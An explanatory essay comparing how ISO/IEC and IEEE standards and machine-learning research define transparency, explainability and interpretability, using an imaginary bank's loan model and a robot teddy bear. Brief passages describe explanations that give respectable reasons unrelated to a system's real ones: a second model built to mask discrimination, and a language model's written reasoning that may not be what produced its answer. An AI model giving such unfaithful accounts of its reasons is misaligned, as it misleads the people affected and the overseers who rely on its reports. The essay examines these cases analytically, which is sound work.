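# What transparency, explainability and interpretability mean in AI standards and in machine-learning research

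## Which standards and which research fields use these words?

People usually ask for transparency, explainability and interpretability when an AI system makes or informs a decision and somebody wants to know the basis for it. Laws, technical standards and research papers all use these words, but with different meanings. In standards they mostly concern information that reaches a person, such as a customer or an auditor, while in much of machine-learning research they concern the computation that turns an input into an output. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and reported that even the AI standards community had no consensus on what explainability or interpretability means. People differed over the type of explanation, the reason for it, its purpose and its audience.

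An imaginary bank scores loan applications with a neural network, a kind of program that learns from past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The bank rejects an applicant and sends a letter giving three reasons: low income, two missed payments and a short credit history. A second program, not the network, produced those reasons. It changed the entries on the application one at a time, recorded how far the score moved, and listed the three entries that moved it most.

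A bank's network might score an application and list three factors behind the score. A standards writer and a researcher could agree on these facts but disagree about whether the model is explainable, because they use the word differently. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, explainability has to do with expressing the factors behind a result, so the standards writer can correctly call the model explainable. The researcher wants to know how the network got from the application to the score. She can correctly say the model is not explainable, because the list doesn't show the steps between the factors and the score, and she can't yet tell whether those are the right three factors.

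### What a technical standard is, and how much force it has

*Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021), the drafting rules for ISO and IEC standards, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their members are national standards bodies, which vote on the standards. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it.

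In an ISO/IEC standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformance, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it can decline. ISO/IEC rules say that requirements must be objectively verifiable, and give "sufficiently strong" as an example of wording to avoid. "Sufficiently explainable" would presumably fail for the same reason, which may be part of why committees tend to write guidance about explainability rather than requirements for it.

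The type of document also matters. For an International Standard, ISO/IEC (2026) require at least two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. A draft normally has to pass two such ballots, but a committee can skip the second if it makes no technical changes after the first.

A Technical Specification is easier to approve than an International Standard. It needs only one ballot, with two-thirds in favour and no limit on the share of votes against. Committees use it when the subject is still developing, or when a draft has failed its vote as an International Standard and they still want to publish something. ISO describes it as a document for immediate use and feedback that may later become a full standard. The drafting rules permit competing Technical Specifications on the same subject, provided none conflicts with an existing International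 Standard. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, whereas a Technical Report may contain only information, not even recommendations. The committee can still rewrite or cancel a draft of any of these documents.

The main ISO/IEC text on explainability and interpretability, TS 6254, is a Technical Specification. ISO/IEC (2025) published it in September 2025 as guidance on methods for meeting stakeholders' explainability objectives. A stakeholder is any person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe itself affected. The general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and a taxonomy of transparency, ISO/IEC 12792, are both full International Standards. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that a vote failed, because a committee can choose to produce a Technical Specification from the start. But a reader who cites TS 6254 as "the ISO standard"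 on interpretability is claiming more agreement than the document type guarantees.

### Who writes the AI standards

The ISO/IEC texts come from the subcommittee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). It dates from 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, SC 42 had 44 published standards and another 48 in development in July 2026.

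The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional organisation, writes standards through its Standards Association. Its standard IEEE 7001 covers the transparency of autonomous systems, which include care robots and medical diagnosis software. IEEE (2022) describes the standard as a set of measurable, testable levels of transparency, so that an assessor can determine which level a system reaches.

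Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, run by the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, it adopts international documents, including those of SC 42, and writes new ones where European needs differ. Many of the new documents support the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Some may become harmonised standards, and products that follow those are presumed to comply with the law. The new standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft in Portail Qualité's July 2026 list.

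These bodies are in regular contact. ISO lists IEEE, the European Commission and the OECD among the organisations in formal liaison with SC 42, so ignorance of each other's work is not a very good explanation for any differences between their definitions.

### What a definitions clause does

Clause 3 of every ISO or IEC standard is "Terms and definitions", and it is required even when it has no entries. When it has entries, it opens with "For the purposes of this document", which limits the definitions to that document. The definitions in a vocabulary such as ISO/IEC 22989 are meant for wider use, because the committee wrote it for other standards to draw on. ISO and IEC encourage committees to reuse existing entries, and a committee that alters a borrowed entry has to describe the change.

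A definition must also be able to replace the term in its context. You can test a definition of "explainability" by substituting it for the word in a sentence and checking whether the sentence still means what its author intended.

A definition in a standard is not allowed to contain a requirement, so a committee can define transparency without requiring anyone to provide it. The requirements for a conforming organisation are in the "shall" sentences of later clauses, if there are any.

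A word can have two definitions, even within one document. The drafting rules use "die" as an example. In extrusion, it is a metal block with a shaped hole that plastic comes out through, and in moulding, it is the set of parts around the cavity where the plastic takes its form. Each sense gets its own entry, with the field in angle brackets. Confusion between two senses of "explainable" is harder to notice than an order for the wrong die, and it can go undetected through an entire procurement.

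### Why people know these texts from fragments

TS 6254 costs 204 Swiss francs, which is not much for a company but is enough to stop most people who only want to check a sentence. They can instead use retailers' previews or ISO's public database of terms and definitions, but with either one they may see the definition without the clauses that apply it.

Previews may stop before the definition. One retailer's preview of ISO/IEC (2022), the AI vocabulary, ends partway through clause 3.2, but the terms related to trustworthiness, including explainability and transparency, start at clause 3.5. The retailer sells the full text, but ISO/IEC (2022) is one of the exceptions that anyone can get free of charge.

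ISO and IEC offer some documents free but have a business model that depends on sales, whereas industry consortia give their standards away. A joint ISO/IEC task force discussed this difference, as well as growing pressure from governments for harmonised standards and what that might mean for free access (ISO/IEC, 2024). It recommended continuing to offer some documents free and proposed criteria for choosing them, which cover documents such as reference models, purely introductory parts, and texts already free elsewhere. TS 6254, a guide to methods, does not obviously qualify. In January 2023, IEEE announced free access to its AI ethics and governance standards, and the programme includes IEEE 7001 (IEEE, 2023).

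### What a model is, and why a large one is hard to read

A trained model is a mathematical function whose numbers came from data. Suppose the bank had used a very simple one:

score = 0.4 × income in thousands − 15 × missed payments + 2 × years of credit history

The numbers 0.4, −15 and 2 are the model's parameters. A training procedure, rather than anyone at the bank, chose them by adjusting them repeatedly until the scores fitted the records of past borrowers. Anyone can still understand the result. Each missed payment lowers the score by 15 points, whoever the applicant is.

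A neural network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own parameters, adds the products together with one more parameter, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is to turn negative sums into zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the unit's inputs, and the w's and b are its parameters. One unit is hardly more difficult to understand than the simple model above, but thousands of units feeding into each other are much harder. A modest network with 20 entries from the application form, two layers of 100 units and a single output unit has 2,100 + 10,100 + 101 = 12,301 parameters. Because a unit outputs zero for some applicants and not for others, the effect of a missed payment depends on everything else on the form. It might lower one person's score by 15 points without changing another's.

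The bank could give the applicant all 12,301 numbers, keeping nothing secret, and the applicant would still learn nothing from them, because the numbers have no labels and none has a meaning apart from the rest. Nannini and colleagues write that as a model grows, the relations among its parts multiply and people can no longer interpret it directly. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are a far more extreme case, since the large ones have many billions of parameters. Training adjusts these parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the model writes by making such predictions repeatedly.

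The model is also only one part of what people use. ISO/IEC define an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Their definition of "model" is much wider than the machine-learning sense and covers any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a thing or process. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC (2025), adds the term "AI model" for a model used in an AI system. In practice, the AI model is the trained function inside a larger product, the AI system. A chatbot's system also includes its standing instructions, filters and any search tool it can call.

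The program that compiles the reasons is part of the bank's system. If the bank deleted that program, the network would still compute exactly the same scores. So the standards writer who called the model explainable was speaking a little loosely, and would probably say "system" if asked to be precise. The researcher was complaining about the model itself.

### The two research fields

Explainable AI, or XAI, developed around predictions about people and images, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a scan shows a tumour. Some XAI researchers build models that people can follow from the start. Others analyse an existing model after its training to produce what is called a post-hoc explanation. The bank's letter is a post-hoc explanation, and it is local because it concerns a single applicant rather than the network's general behaviour.

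Any post-hoc explanation raises the question of faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. The bank's method can fail this test. Suppose that a recent change of address and a temporary job contract are each enough to keep the score low. When the program alters only the address, the score doesn't change, because the contract still keeps it low. When the program restores the address and alters the contract, the score doesn't change either. The letter then omits both entries, although together they may account for most of the refusal, and it looks as convincing as a faithful one. In 2023, Nannini and colleagues listed faithful explanations for a broad range of models, and usable benchmarks for judging them, among the field's open challenges.

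Researchers in human-computer interaction also use these words when they study what explanations are for. An applicant may want to contest a decision, a developer may want to find a bug, and an auditor may want to judge whether the model is ready for use. A letter explaining the decision may be good enough for the applicant but useless to the developer.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations inside a network that produce an output. They study which units respond to what, how the units combine, and whether changing an internal value changes the output as they predicted. Much of the work concerns language models, where the input is open-ended text rather than a form with 20 entries to vary. In the bank example, this might mean finding a group of units that together track something like unstable income, then changing their values to see whether the score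 changes.

So the researcher who rejected the bank's claim does not represent all researchers. A researcher in explainable AI might accept the letter as an explanation and want to test its faithfulness. A researcher in mechanistic interpretability would more likely say that the bank has not yet looked at the model.

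## What do the words mean in ISO/IEC standards?

ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary, defines the transparency of a system in clause 3.5.15 as the property that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), the March 2025 draft of TS 6254, reprints the definition with its two notes. A bank could meet this definition without ever letting an outsider see its network's parameters, as long as it gave relevant stakeholders appropriate information about the system.

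### "Appropriate", "relevant" and "communicated"

The definition depends mostly on the word "appropriate". The first note gives examples of appropriate information, including the system's features and components, the goals and choices behind its design, its performance, its limitations, where its data came from, and its labelling protocols (the instructions people follow when they tag training examples). None of these is compulsory. The bank could write a brochure about features and design goals and leave out how often the system gets things wrong. Whether that brochure is appropriate depends on who is judging, and the entry doesn't say who that should be.

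The ISO/IEC definition of a stakeholder includes people who only believe that a decision affects them. The word "relevant" narrows this group, but there is no rule for how far. The rejected applicant and the financial regulator are clearly relevant. A tenants' group that suspects the bank of avoiding its neighbourhood is certainly a stakeholder, but the bank could dispute whether the group is a relevant one.

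"Communicated" is a stronger word than "made available", which Orange, the French telecoms company, uses when it restates the entry. ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, uses nearly the same phrase as Orange. A document on the bank's website is available, but if the applicant has never heard of it, nobody has communicated it to her. Communicating information doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it either, since the bank could send her 300 pages of validation statistics. Unlike the entry for systems, the vocabulary's separate entry for the transparency of organisations requires an organisation to communicate its activities and decisions in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable way.

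The second note says that disclosing some aspects of a system can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. If the bank published its exact thresholds, fraudsters could tailor their forms to meet them, and publishing its training records would reveal past borrowers' finances. Orange also describes how an attacker can rebuild a model by collecting enough of its predictions and explanations. More disclosure therefore doesn't always mean more ISO transparency, and a bank may be right to withhold its parameters.

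Some of the listed items, such as components and design choices, concern the inside of a system, but a description of them is enough. The entry does not require that stakeholders have access to the model itself.

The ISO definition also doesn't mention truth. Suppose the bank tells a regulator that its system's predictions are right 92% of the time, when the real figure is 81%. The topic and the recipient are both suitable, but the information is false. An auditor would probably take "appropriate" to rule out a false figure, but then that one word has to cover topic, amount, confidentiality and truth. Anyone who accuses the bank of failing at ISO transparency must first establish that "appropriate" includes "true". IEEE avoided that argument by putting an honesty condition in its definition.

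### Transparency in three other standards

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 12792, is a taxonomy of transparency. It adopts the vocabulary's terms, but its introduction restates transparency as the property that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". "Relevant" now describes the information instead of the stakeholders, and stakeholders now have to receive that information. The introduction gives the example of a customer working out whether a system suits their situation.

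The rest is a catalogue of things a supplier might disclose about the system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The entries include labour practices, environmental effects, intended purposes, precluded uses, hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training) and the provenance of data. The entry "Access to internal elements" takes up about one page of more than 40. A clause before the catalogue covers constraints on disclosure. The document is meant to help stakeholders identify and address needs for transparency, so a supplier could work through all of it and still decide not to give access to internal elements.

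ISO/IEC 25059, *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE) — Quality model* (2023), sets out a quality model, which is a list of characteristics that people can specify, measure and evaluate in a product. It defines transparency as the "degree" to which appropriate information reaches relevant stakeholders. The change from "property" to "degree" makes sense because a buyer may want to compare two products. The standard's note on appropriate information is shorter than the vocabulary's and omits performance, limitations, data sources and labelling protocols.

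The explanatory clause on transparency begins, like the definition, with information for stakeholders, and again mentions training data and performance benchmarks. A few lines later, it describes a different property, which is whether outsiders can inspect how the system works. Transparent systems "document, log or display their internal processes", and a system with low transparency "has internal workings which are difficult to inspect externally". The bank might send every applicant, auditor and regulator exactly what they need while running a network whose workings nobody outside can inspect. Its transparency would be high under the definition but low under the explanation three pages later.

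ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside an organisation, treats transparency as a matter of reporting. According to Aviso Consultancy's *Information for interested parties*, one of the standard's controls covers the information that an organisation gives to customers or regulators, such as technical documentation, and the deadline for providing it.

### Two definitions of explainability

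ISO/IEC has two definitions of explainability, published three years apart. In the vocabulary, a system is explainable if it can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that people understand. ITI and Orange both give this wording. ITI adds, following the vocabulary, that the aim is to answer "why" without arguing that the decision was the best one. TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

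The vocabulary's older definition requires a system to express factors, whereas the newer one in TS 6254 seems to require only that people can understand the reasons for its results. If a bank used the simple scoring formula and sent applicants no reasons, its system would express no factors, so the older definition arguably excludes it. But a loan officer with the formula can understand the reasons for any score, which is enough for TS 6254. A note to the newer definition supports this reading, because it counts methods that enable people to interpret a system as explainability methods, alongside those that produce explanations.

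The newer definition also depends on the audience. The formula is explainable to the loan officer, but perhaps not to an applicant unfamiliar with weighted sums. A supplier's claim that a system is explainable in the TS 6254 sense is therefore incomplete unless the supplier specifies to whom.

"Behaviour" also covers more than "results". In the March 2025 draft, it means any observable effect of how a system decides, including a relationship among several decisions or a statistical property of all of them. For example, "Why does the bank refuse twice as many people in the north of the city?" is a question about behaviour, even though one cannot answer it by looking at a single result. Orange suggests broadening the vocabulary's definition in the same way.

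The older definition is stricter in one respect. It concerns factors "influencing" the results, so it excludes anything that had no influence on them. TS 6254 instead refers to "reasons", which can be either rationales or justifications according to the draft's overview, so its definition allows much more to count as an explanation.

Both definitions are in force, each for its own document. ISO/IEC 12792 adopts all the vocabulary's terms, while TS 6254 has its own list, partly copied from the vocabulary and partly new. The Technical Specification therefore presumably doesn't contradict the International Standard, but a buyer whose contract requires a system to be "explainable as defined by ISO" still can't tell which definition applies. The older wording may also change, as ISO lists two amendments to the vocabulary in development.

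### Why TS 6254 uses an umbrella term

ISO/IEC acknowledge in the introduction to TS 6254 that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency", because people discuss the same methods under the names explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. For example, on a single page of its paper, ITI says that explainability answers the question "why", then suggests that explainability differs from interpretability in being "focused more on the how". ITI also counts both as forms of transparency. Orange uses "interpretability" to mean a target audience's understanding of a system's behaviour, which is almost exactly what TS 6254 calls explainability.

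Regulators ask for these things under different names, and suppliers need to know which methods could help them comply. TS 6254 therefore groups the methods under the umbrella term "explainability", whichever term a regulation uses.

In 2022 ITI listed the project as "Objectives and approaches for explainability of ML models and AI systems", with no mention of interpretability. By March 2025 the committee was adding the word, and one page of the marked-up draft has "explainability of and interpretability of machine learning". The published title includes "interpretability", but the draft's 30 definitions have no entry for the word by itself, only for "interpretation" and "intrinsic interpretability".

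TS 6254 uses "explainability" as an umbrella term, which makes it easier to find a method but harder to tell which one somebody has used. The standard's published contents list covers error analysis, ablation (removing part of a system to see what changes), post-hoc methods, models that people can read by design, and systems that generate a rationale as an extra output. A supplier that builds a model any customer can follow and a supplier that sorts its system's mistakes into categories could both truthfully claim to have used an approach to explainability from TS 6254.

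### From rationale to explanation

A free preview of the published text ends after the definition of explainability, so the wording of later terms here comes from the March 2025 draft. The published entry for explainability uses the draft's numbers for "AI system" (3.4) and "behaviour" (3.22). That suggests the committee changed little of the numbering, although it could have reworded any entry.

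In ISO/IEC's draft, a decision is whatever the system produces to fulfil its task, such as a refusal, a sentence or an image. The decision process is the set of steps and criteria by which the system analyses an input and chooses among the possible outcomes. A cause is any circumstance that can lead to a given decision, even if it caused nothing on the occasion in question.

A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system based its decision. Someone who gives a rationale for a single decision claims that certain causes affected the process. A justification is information, or an analysis of it, that is "sufficient to choose a given decision among the possible outcomes". Someone who gives a justification makes no claim about which causes affected the process.

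Neither category contains the other. Two missed payments might lower an applicant's score without being enough for a refusal. They would then be part of the rationale but not a justification. Another fact might be enough to justify a refusal but have played no part in the decision.

In this text, an explanation is the result of a person or program expressing "a given rationale or justification" in a way that humans can understand. An interpretation is a person's understanding of such a rationale or justification, which they can reach through an explanation or by looking for themselves, as the loan officer does with her formula.

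The "or" in the definition of explanation is easy to miss, and a good deal follows from it.

### A refusal with the wrong reason

Suppose the imaginary bank's network has in effect learned a two-step procedure. It first refuses anyone from a handful of postcodes where past borrowers often failed to repay, then anyone else who earns less than €18,000 a year. Nobody at the bank has noticed this. A second program writes the refusal letters by searching past decisions for simple conditions that always ended in a refusal, and it finds that the bank has refused every applicant earning under €18,000.

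An applicant from one of those postcodes earns €16,000. The network rejects her application at the first step, so her income plays no part in the decision, but her letter gives low income as the reason.

Every fact in the letter is correct, since her income is below €18,000 and that is enough for a refusal. Low income is therefore a justification, and because the letter expresses it in a form she can understand, she has received an explanation under the draft's definitions. But the rationale was her postcode, which the letter doesn't mention. If she reapplies with an income of €20,000, the network will refuse her again.

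The letter would have been less misleading if it had described the system in general. A rationale that doesn't concern a specific decision identifies causes that can affect the system's behaviour, past or future, and low income does account for many of the bank's refusals. But the letter presented low income as the reason for one decision. The draft distinguishes these two kinds of explanation, calling an explanation of how a model's predictions come about in general "global" and an explanation of a single prediction "local".

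Would testing the letter's rule reveal the mistake? The draft defines behavioural accuracy as how well the outcomes an explanation leads to fit the system's actual decisions. It doesn't give a formula, but the simplest one is the share of decisions that match. Suppose 1,000 people apply. Of the 120 who live in the excluded postcodes, 90 earn less than €18,000. Of the other 880, 110 earn less than that.

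refusals by the network = 120 + 110 = 230

refusals under the letter's rule = 90 + 110 = 200

matching decisions = 1,000 − 30 = 970, or 97%

The rule is wrong only for the 30 people in the excluded postcodes who earn enough, so its behavioural accuracy is 97%. But income was the rationale for only 110 of the 230 refusals. Behavioural accuracy measures how well an explanation predicts decisions, and an explanation can predict them very well while being wrong about why the system made them.

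The letter also does well on simulatability, which the draft defines as the ability of humans to take the information they have received, apply the criteria mentally and obtain the output. The applicant can compare her salary with the threshold and arrive at "refused". Lipton's version, which machine-learning researchers use, tests the whole model, whereas a person could apply the draft's version to a letter alone.

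### Right reasons

The same draft's overview lists objectives that explainability helps to achieve, including "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons". An auditor with that objective might read the applicant's letter, see that low income is a good reason for refusing a loan, and close the file. She would have an explanation in the draft's sense, but she would not have checked whether low income was the actual reason for the refusal.

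Two sentences before the list of objectives, the overview equates reasons with rationales or justifications, but only "rationale" can replace "reason" in this objective. "Ensuring that a decision was taken for the right rationale" is clumsy but makes sense. "Ensuring that a decision was taken for the right justification" doesn't, because something can justify a decision even if the system didn't use it to make that decision.

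ISO/IEC partly address this in the same overview, where the appropriate way to achieve explainability depends on the context and the stakeholder. An auditor who wants to check reasons can therefore insist on a rationale. This is sensible, but she has to know whether the explanation she has is a rationale, and the other kind is also called an explanation.

There is also a case for counting justifications as explanations. It may be impossible for anyone to state the rationale for a large network's decision, and a definition that required one would leave many systems in use without explanations. People also ask whether a decision was defensible, and a justification is an answer to that question. Appeal courts sometimes uphold a ruling on a ground that the lower court never relied on, and few people think that absurd. A manager reviewing the refusal might want to know only whether a careful lender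 could have made it.

The applicant instead wants to know what to change, or whether to complain. For both purposes, the justification is worse than no letter because it directs her attention to the wrong thing. Orange gives an example of deliberate deception from work by Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan. A nightclub bouncer turns somebody away for a discriminatory reason and blames their clothes. A company can do the same with software by building a second model that reaches the same conclusion on respectable grounds. In the draft's terms, that second model produces justifications. The bank's letter-writing program did too, although nobody intended to deceive.

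The older definition, in ISO/IEC 22989, handles the case better, at least when the letter is about one decision. Low income didn't influence this refusal, so a system that names it has not expressed an important factor influencing the result. The bank could argue that the definition says "results", in the plural, and that income does influence many of those. Still, its letter would be easier to defend under TS 6254.

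The distinction between rationale and justification is still probably the most useful thing in the draft's definitions, because it lets a buyer or regulator ask a supplier whether an explanation is a rationale and how the supplier knows. The same question applies to the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, which could justify the answer without having produced it.

### Closed boxes, opaque boxes and open weights

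The draft has separate entries for two meanings of "black box" and lists that term as an alternative name in both. A closed box is a system or model from which a program can obtain only outputs, while an opaque box is one that doesn't offer intrinsic interpretability. The draft distinguishes the entries with the labels "access" and "explainability" in angle brackets, following the convention in the drafting rules.

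A model has intrinsic interpretability if it holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". A note adds that a person must be able to understand what they find, not just have access to it. The committee's example is a structure of millions of parameters, which does not usually qualify.

A system can have either property without the other. If the bank used the simple scoring formula and kept it secret, the system would be closed but not opaque, since outsiders would need to see only one line of text to understand how it works. A language model whose developer has published its weights (another word for its parameters) isn't closed, because anyone can download it, read every number and watch every intermediate value as it runs. But its decision process is held in billions of unlabelled numbers, so by the note's standard it is about as opaque as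 it was before the weights were published.

Open weights are still useful because they let outside researchers use methods that need access to the model's internals, while a closed box allows only methods that work from inputs and outputs, such as changing the entries on a loan form one at a time. But analysing a trained model produces post-hoc explanations, and the draft mentions that people often use these with opaque boxes. On a strict reading, even an excellent post-hoc explanation leaves the model opaque, because opacity depends on what the model's own structure makes intelligible.

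The strict reading may not last. In this definition, "intelligible" has no stated audience or tools, whereas "comprehend" in the definition of explainability has a stated audience. If researchers learned to read a network's parameters as routinely as a radiologist reads a scan, the draft's wording would leave open whether the network had gained intrinsic interpretability without any change to its parameters. The word "usually" in the note may be there to keep that question open.

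For now, a developer who releases a model's weights can correctly announce that the black box is open, in the sense that people have access to the weights. A journalist who takes the announcement to mean that people can now see why the model gives its answers is using the other definition.

### The 2023 workshop

Some people who commented on early drafts of these texts wanted stricter wording. On 11 January 2023 the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, held a workshop on the drafts of ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 6254. Serwano, a consultant at the British standards body BSI, writes in the post *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792* that the workshop centred on the transparency taxonomy. Two experts from the drafting group, Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, guided the discussion among participants from companies, government, regulators, civil society and universities. AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop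 on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* gives the definitions the participants proposed, which the organisers planned to send to the drafting group after a round of online comments.

| Term | Workshop proposal | ISO/IEC wording |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Availability of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" | Communication of "appropriate information" to relevant stakeholders |
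| Explainability, labelled "policy" | Ability to provide "concise, accessible, sufficient and useful explanatory information" beyond the results | No separate entry |
| Explainability, labelled "algorithms" | Ability of a system to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior" | Property that enables an audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour |
| Interpretability | Ease with which a stakeholder can comprehend, among other things, the reasons for the system's behaviour | No entry for the bare word in the March 2025 draft |

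The participants preferred "faithful" to "truthful", but the argument continued in the online comments. One commenter thought "truthful" demanded more, because it would oblige a supplier to disclose the facts as well as represent them honestly, and suggested using both words. Another wanted "trustworthy". Smith replied that he had changed the word to "truthful" for the time being and added a note about the debate. Neither word appears in the definition of transparency that TS 6254 reprints, or in the restatement that introduces ISO/IEC 12792.

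Timing may explain that better than any objection to honesty. ISO/IEC had published the vocabulary in 2022, so the workshop was trying to improve a definition that was already in an International Standard. Committees are supposed to reuse existing entries, and this one did so for transparency, although it departed from the vocabulary for explainability.

The workshop's "policy" sense of explainability was very broad. Its note covered documentation of the development process, statements of a system's limitations and even basic training in algorithms for non-specialists. ISO/IEC call much of this transparency. One commenter also doubted that "policy" and "algorithms" were the right labels. Dropping the policy sense removed the overlap with transparency, but it also removed an explicit warning that officials and engineers use the word "explainability" differently.

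The definition of explainability adopted in TS 6254, in which an audience comprehends the reasons for the system's behaviour, is much closer to the workshop's definition of interpretability than to either of its definitions of explainability. Someone who learned the terms at the workshop would therefore find what they call interpretability defined there as explainability. The published record doesn't show whether the drafting group took the wording from the workshop.

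Another commenter proposed calling a model interpretable if an expert could easily predict its output for any input. Smith promised to pass this on but doubted that the definition would hold in all cases, because he thought understanding an explanation was different from anticipating a prediction. The March 2025 draft has a separate entry for simulatability, and its definition of explainability doesn't mention prediction.

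The workshop's word "correctly" is also missing. It might have ruled out a letter that gives low income as the reason for a refusal when the actual reason was a postcode. It would also have been difficult to apply, since a supplier can't show that the reasons are correct without an independent way of finding out what the network did.

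## How do IEEE, NIST and ETSI define them?

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, give their working group's draft definition of transparency (P7001 was the draft's number before it became IEEE 7001). They define transparency as the transfer of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder. A refusal letter would fail this definition if it gave low income as the reason when the network had used the applicant's postcode.

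Winfield and colleagues explain that "honest" information must be neither false nor deceptive, so the bank couldn't defend its letter by saying that it believed what it wrote, or that the applicant's income really is low. The condition about causes makes IEEE transparency much narrower than ISO transparency. A brochure on design goals and labour practices might be "appropriate information" for ISO/IEC, but it doesn't give the cause of a refusal.

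IEEE defines explainability by how much access non-expert stakeholders have to a system's internal state and to the way it makes decisions. The working group treats it as a subset of transparency, because transparency also includes information that only an expert can use. If the bank keeps a log of its network's internal values that only its engineers and a specialist auditor can understand, the log doesn't make the system more explainable, though it may make it more transparent. The same would be true of a research finding that only other researchers can follow.

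The two definitions don't quite guarantee this relationship by themselves. Anyone who watches a robot lawnmower can work out that it turns round when its bumper touches something. Its decision process is therefore accessible to non-experts, although nobody has transferred any information to them. The definition of explainability also doesn't require honesty. An assessor has to infer the requirements for information transfer and honesty from the working group's remark that explainability is a kind of transparency.

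### Five groups and their levels

The working group set separate measures of transparency for different stakeholders, since a robot's owner and the engineer who repairs it, for example, need to understand different things. It chose five groups: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. Each level above 0 describes something that a system either demonstrably has or doesn't have, which makes transparency testable. Level 1 was for features that well-designed systems already had or could easily add, while some higher levels required techniques that were still being researched.

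IEEE accepted the final text in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise the levels it sets for end users. The draft levels beside them come from Winfield and colleagues, who abridged them and gave only the version for robots.

| Level for end users | Draft, for robots | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
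| 0 | None | No transparency |
| 1 | A user manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | General information on how the system works, including relevant data |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | Answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions |
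| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The clearest change is at level 5, which the draft left empty. In the draft, the user levels are alternatives, so a designer can provide an interactive guide without a manual. The levels for accident investigators, however, build on one another.

| Level for accident investigators | Draft, for robots |
|---|---|
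| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The step from level 2 to level 4 matters after a crash. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars whose recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why. To log reasons, a designer needs access to processes inside the control system that a robot's software interface doesn't normally expose. If the robot follows written rules, the reason might be the rule it applied, but it isn't obvious what to log for a neural network.

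The other three scales have more varied requirements. A system reaches level 1 for the public by identifying itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with documents on how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels they may need the system's source code and the origin of its training data. The lawyers' scale starts with evidence that the company manages quality properly, then adds an ethical risk assessment.

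Some of these measures only loosely fit the definition of transparency. A quality certificate may be honest, but it is hard to see how a lawyer could learn from it what caused a particular accident. The levels cover roughly what each group might want to know about a system and its maker, whereas the definition is only about causes.

### A robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate a transparency assessment on RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an internet connection. It recognises faces, shuffles and crawls, and talks to children through a chatbot. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that a child might come to believe the bear cared for them, that parents might trust it too much, and that an accident would be almost impossible to investigate without an event log. For the transparency assessment, Winfield and colleagues assume that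 the makers have since added the log.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers risks such as addiction and hacking, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, with descriptions of the system and its validation |
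| Accident investigators | 2 | The data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment |

This is a respectable result for a toy, but it could still leave a parent without an explanation of what the bear did. Suppose the bear tells a child at bedtime that it will be sad if she goes to sleep. The manual warns that children may grow too attached, but the parent can't ask the bear why it made that remark, because that feature would require level 3. An investigator would presumably get the time of the remark and whatever the sensors picked up beforehand. The log wouldn't include the bear's decision to make the remark, which is recorded only from level 3, or its reasons, which are recorded only from level 4.

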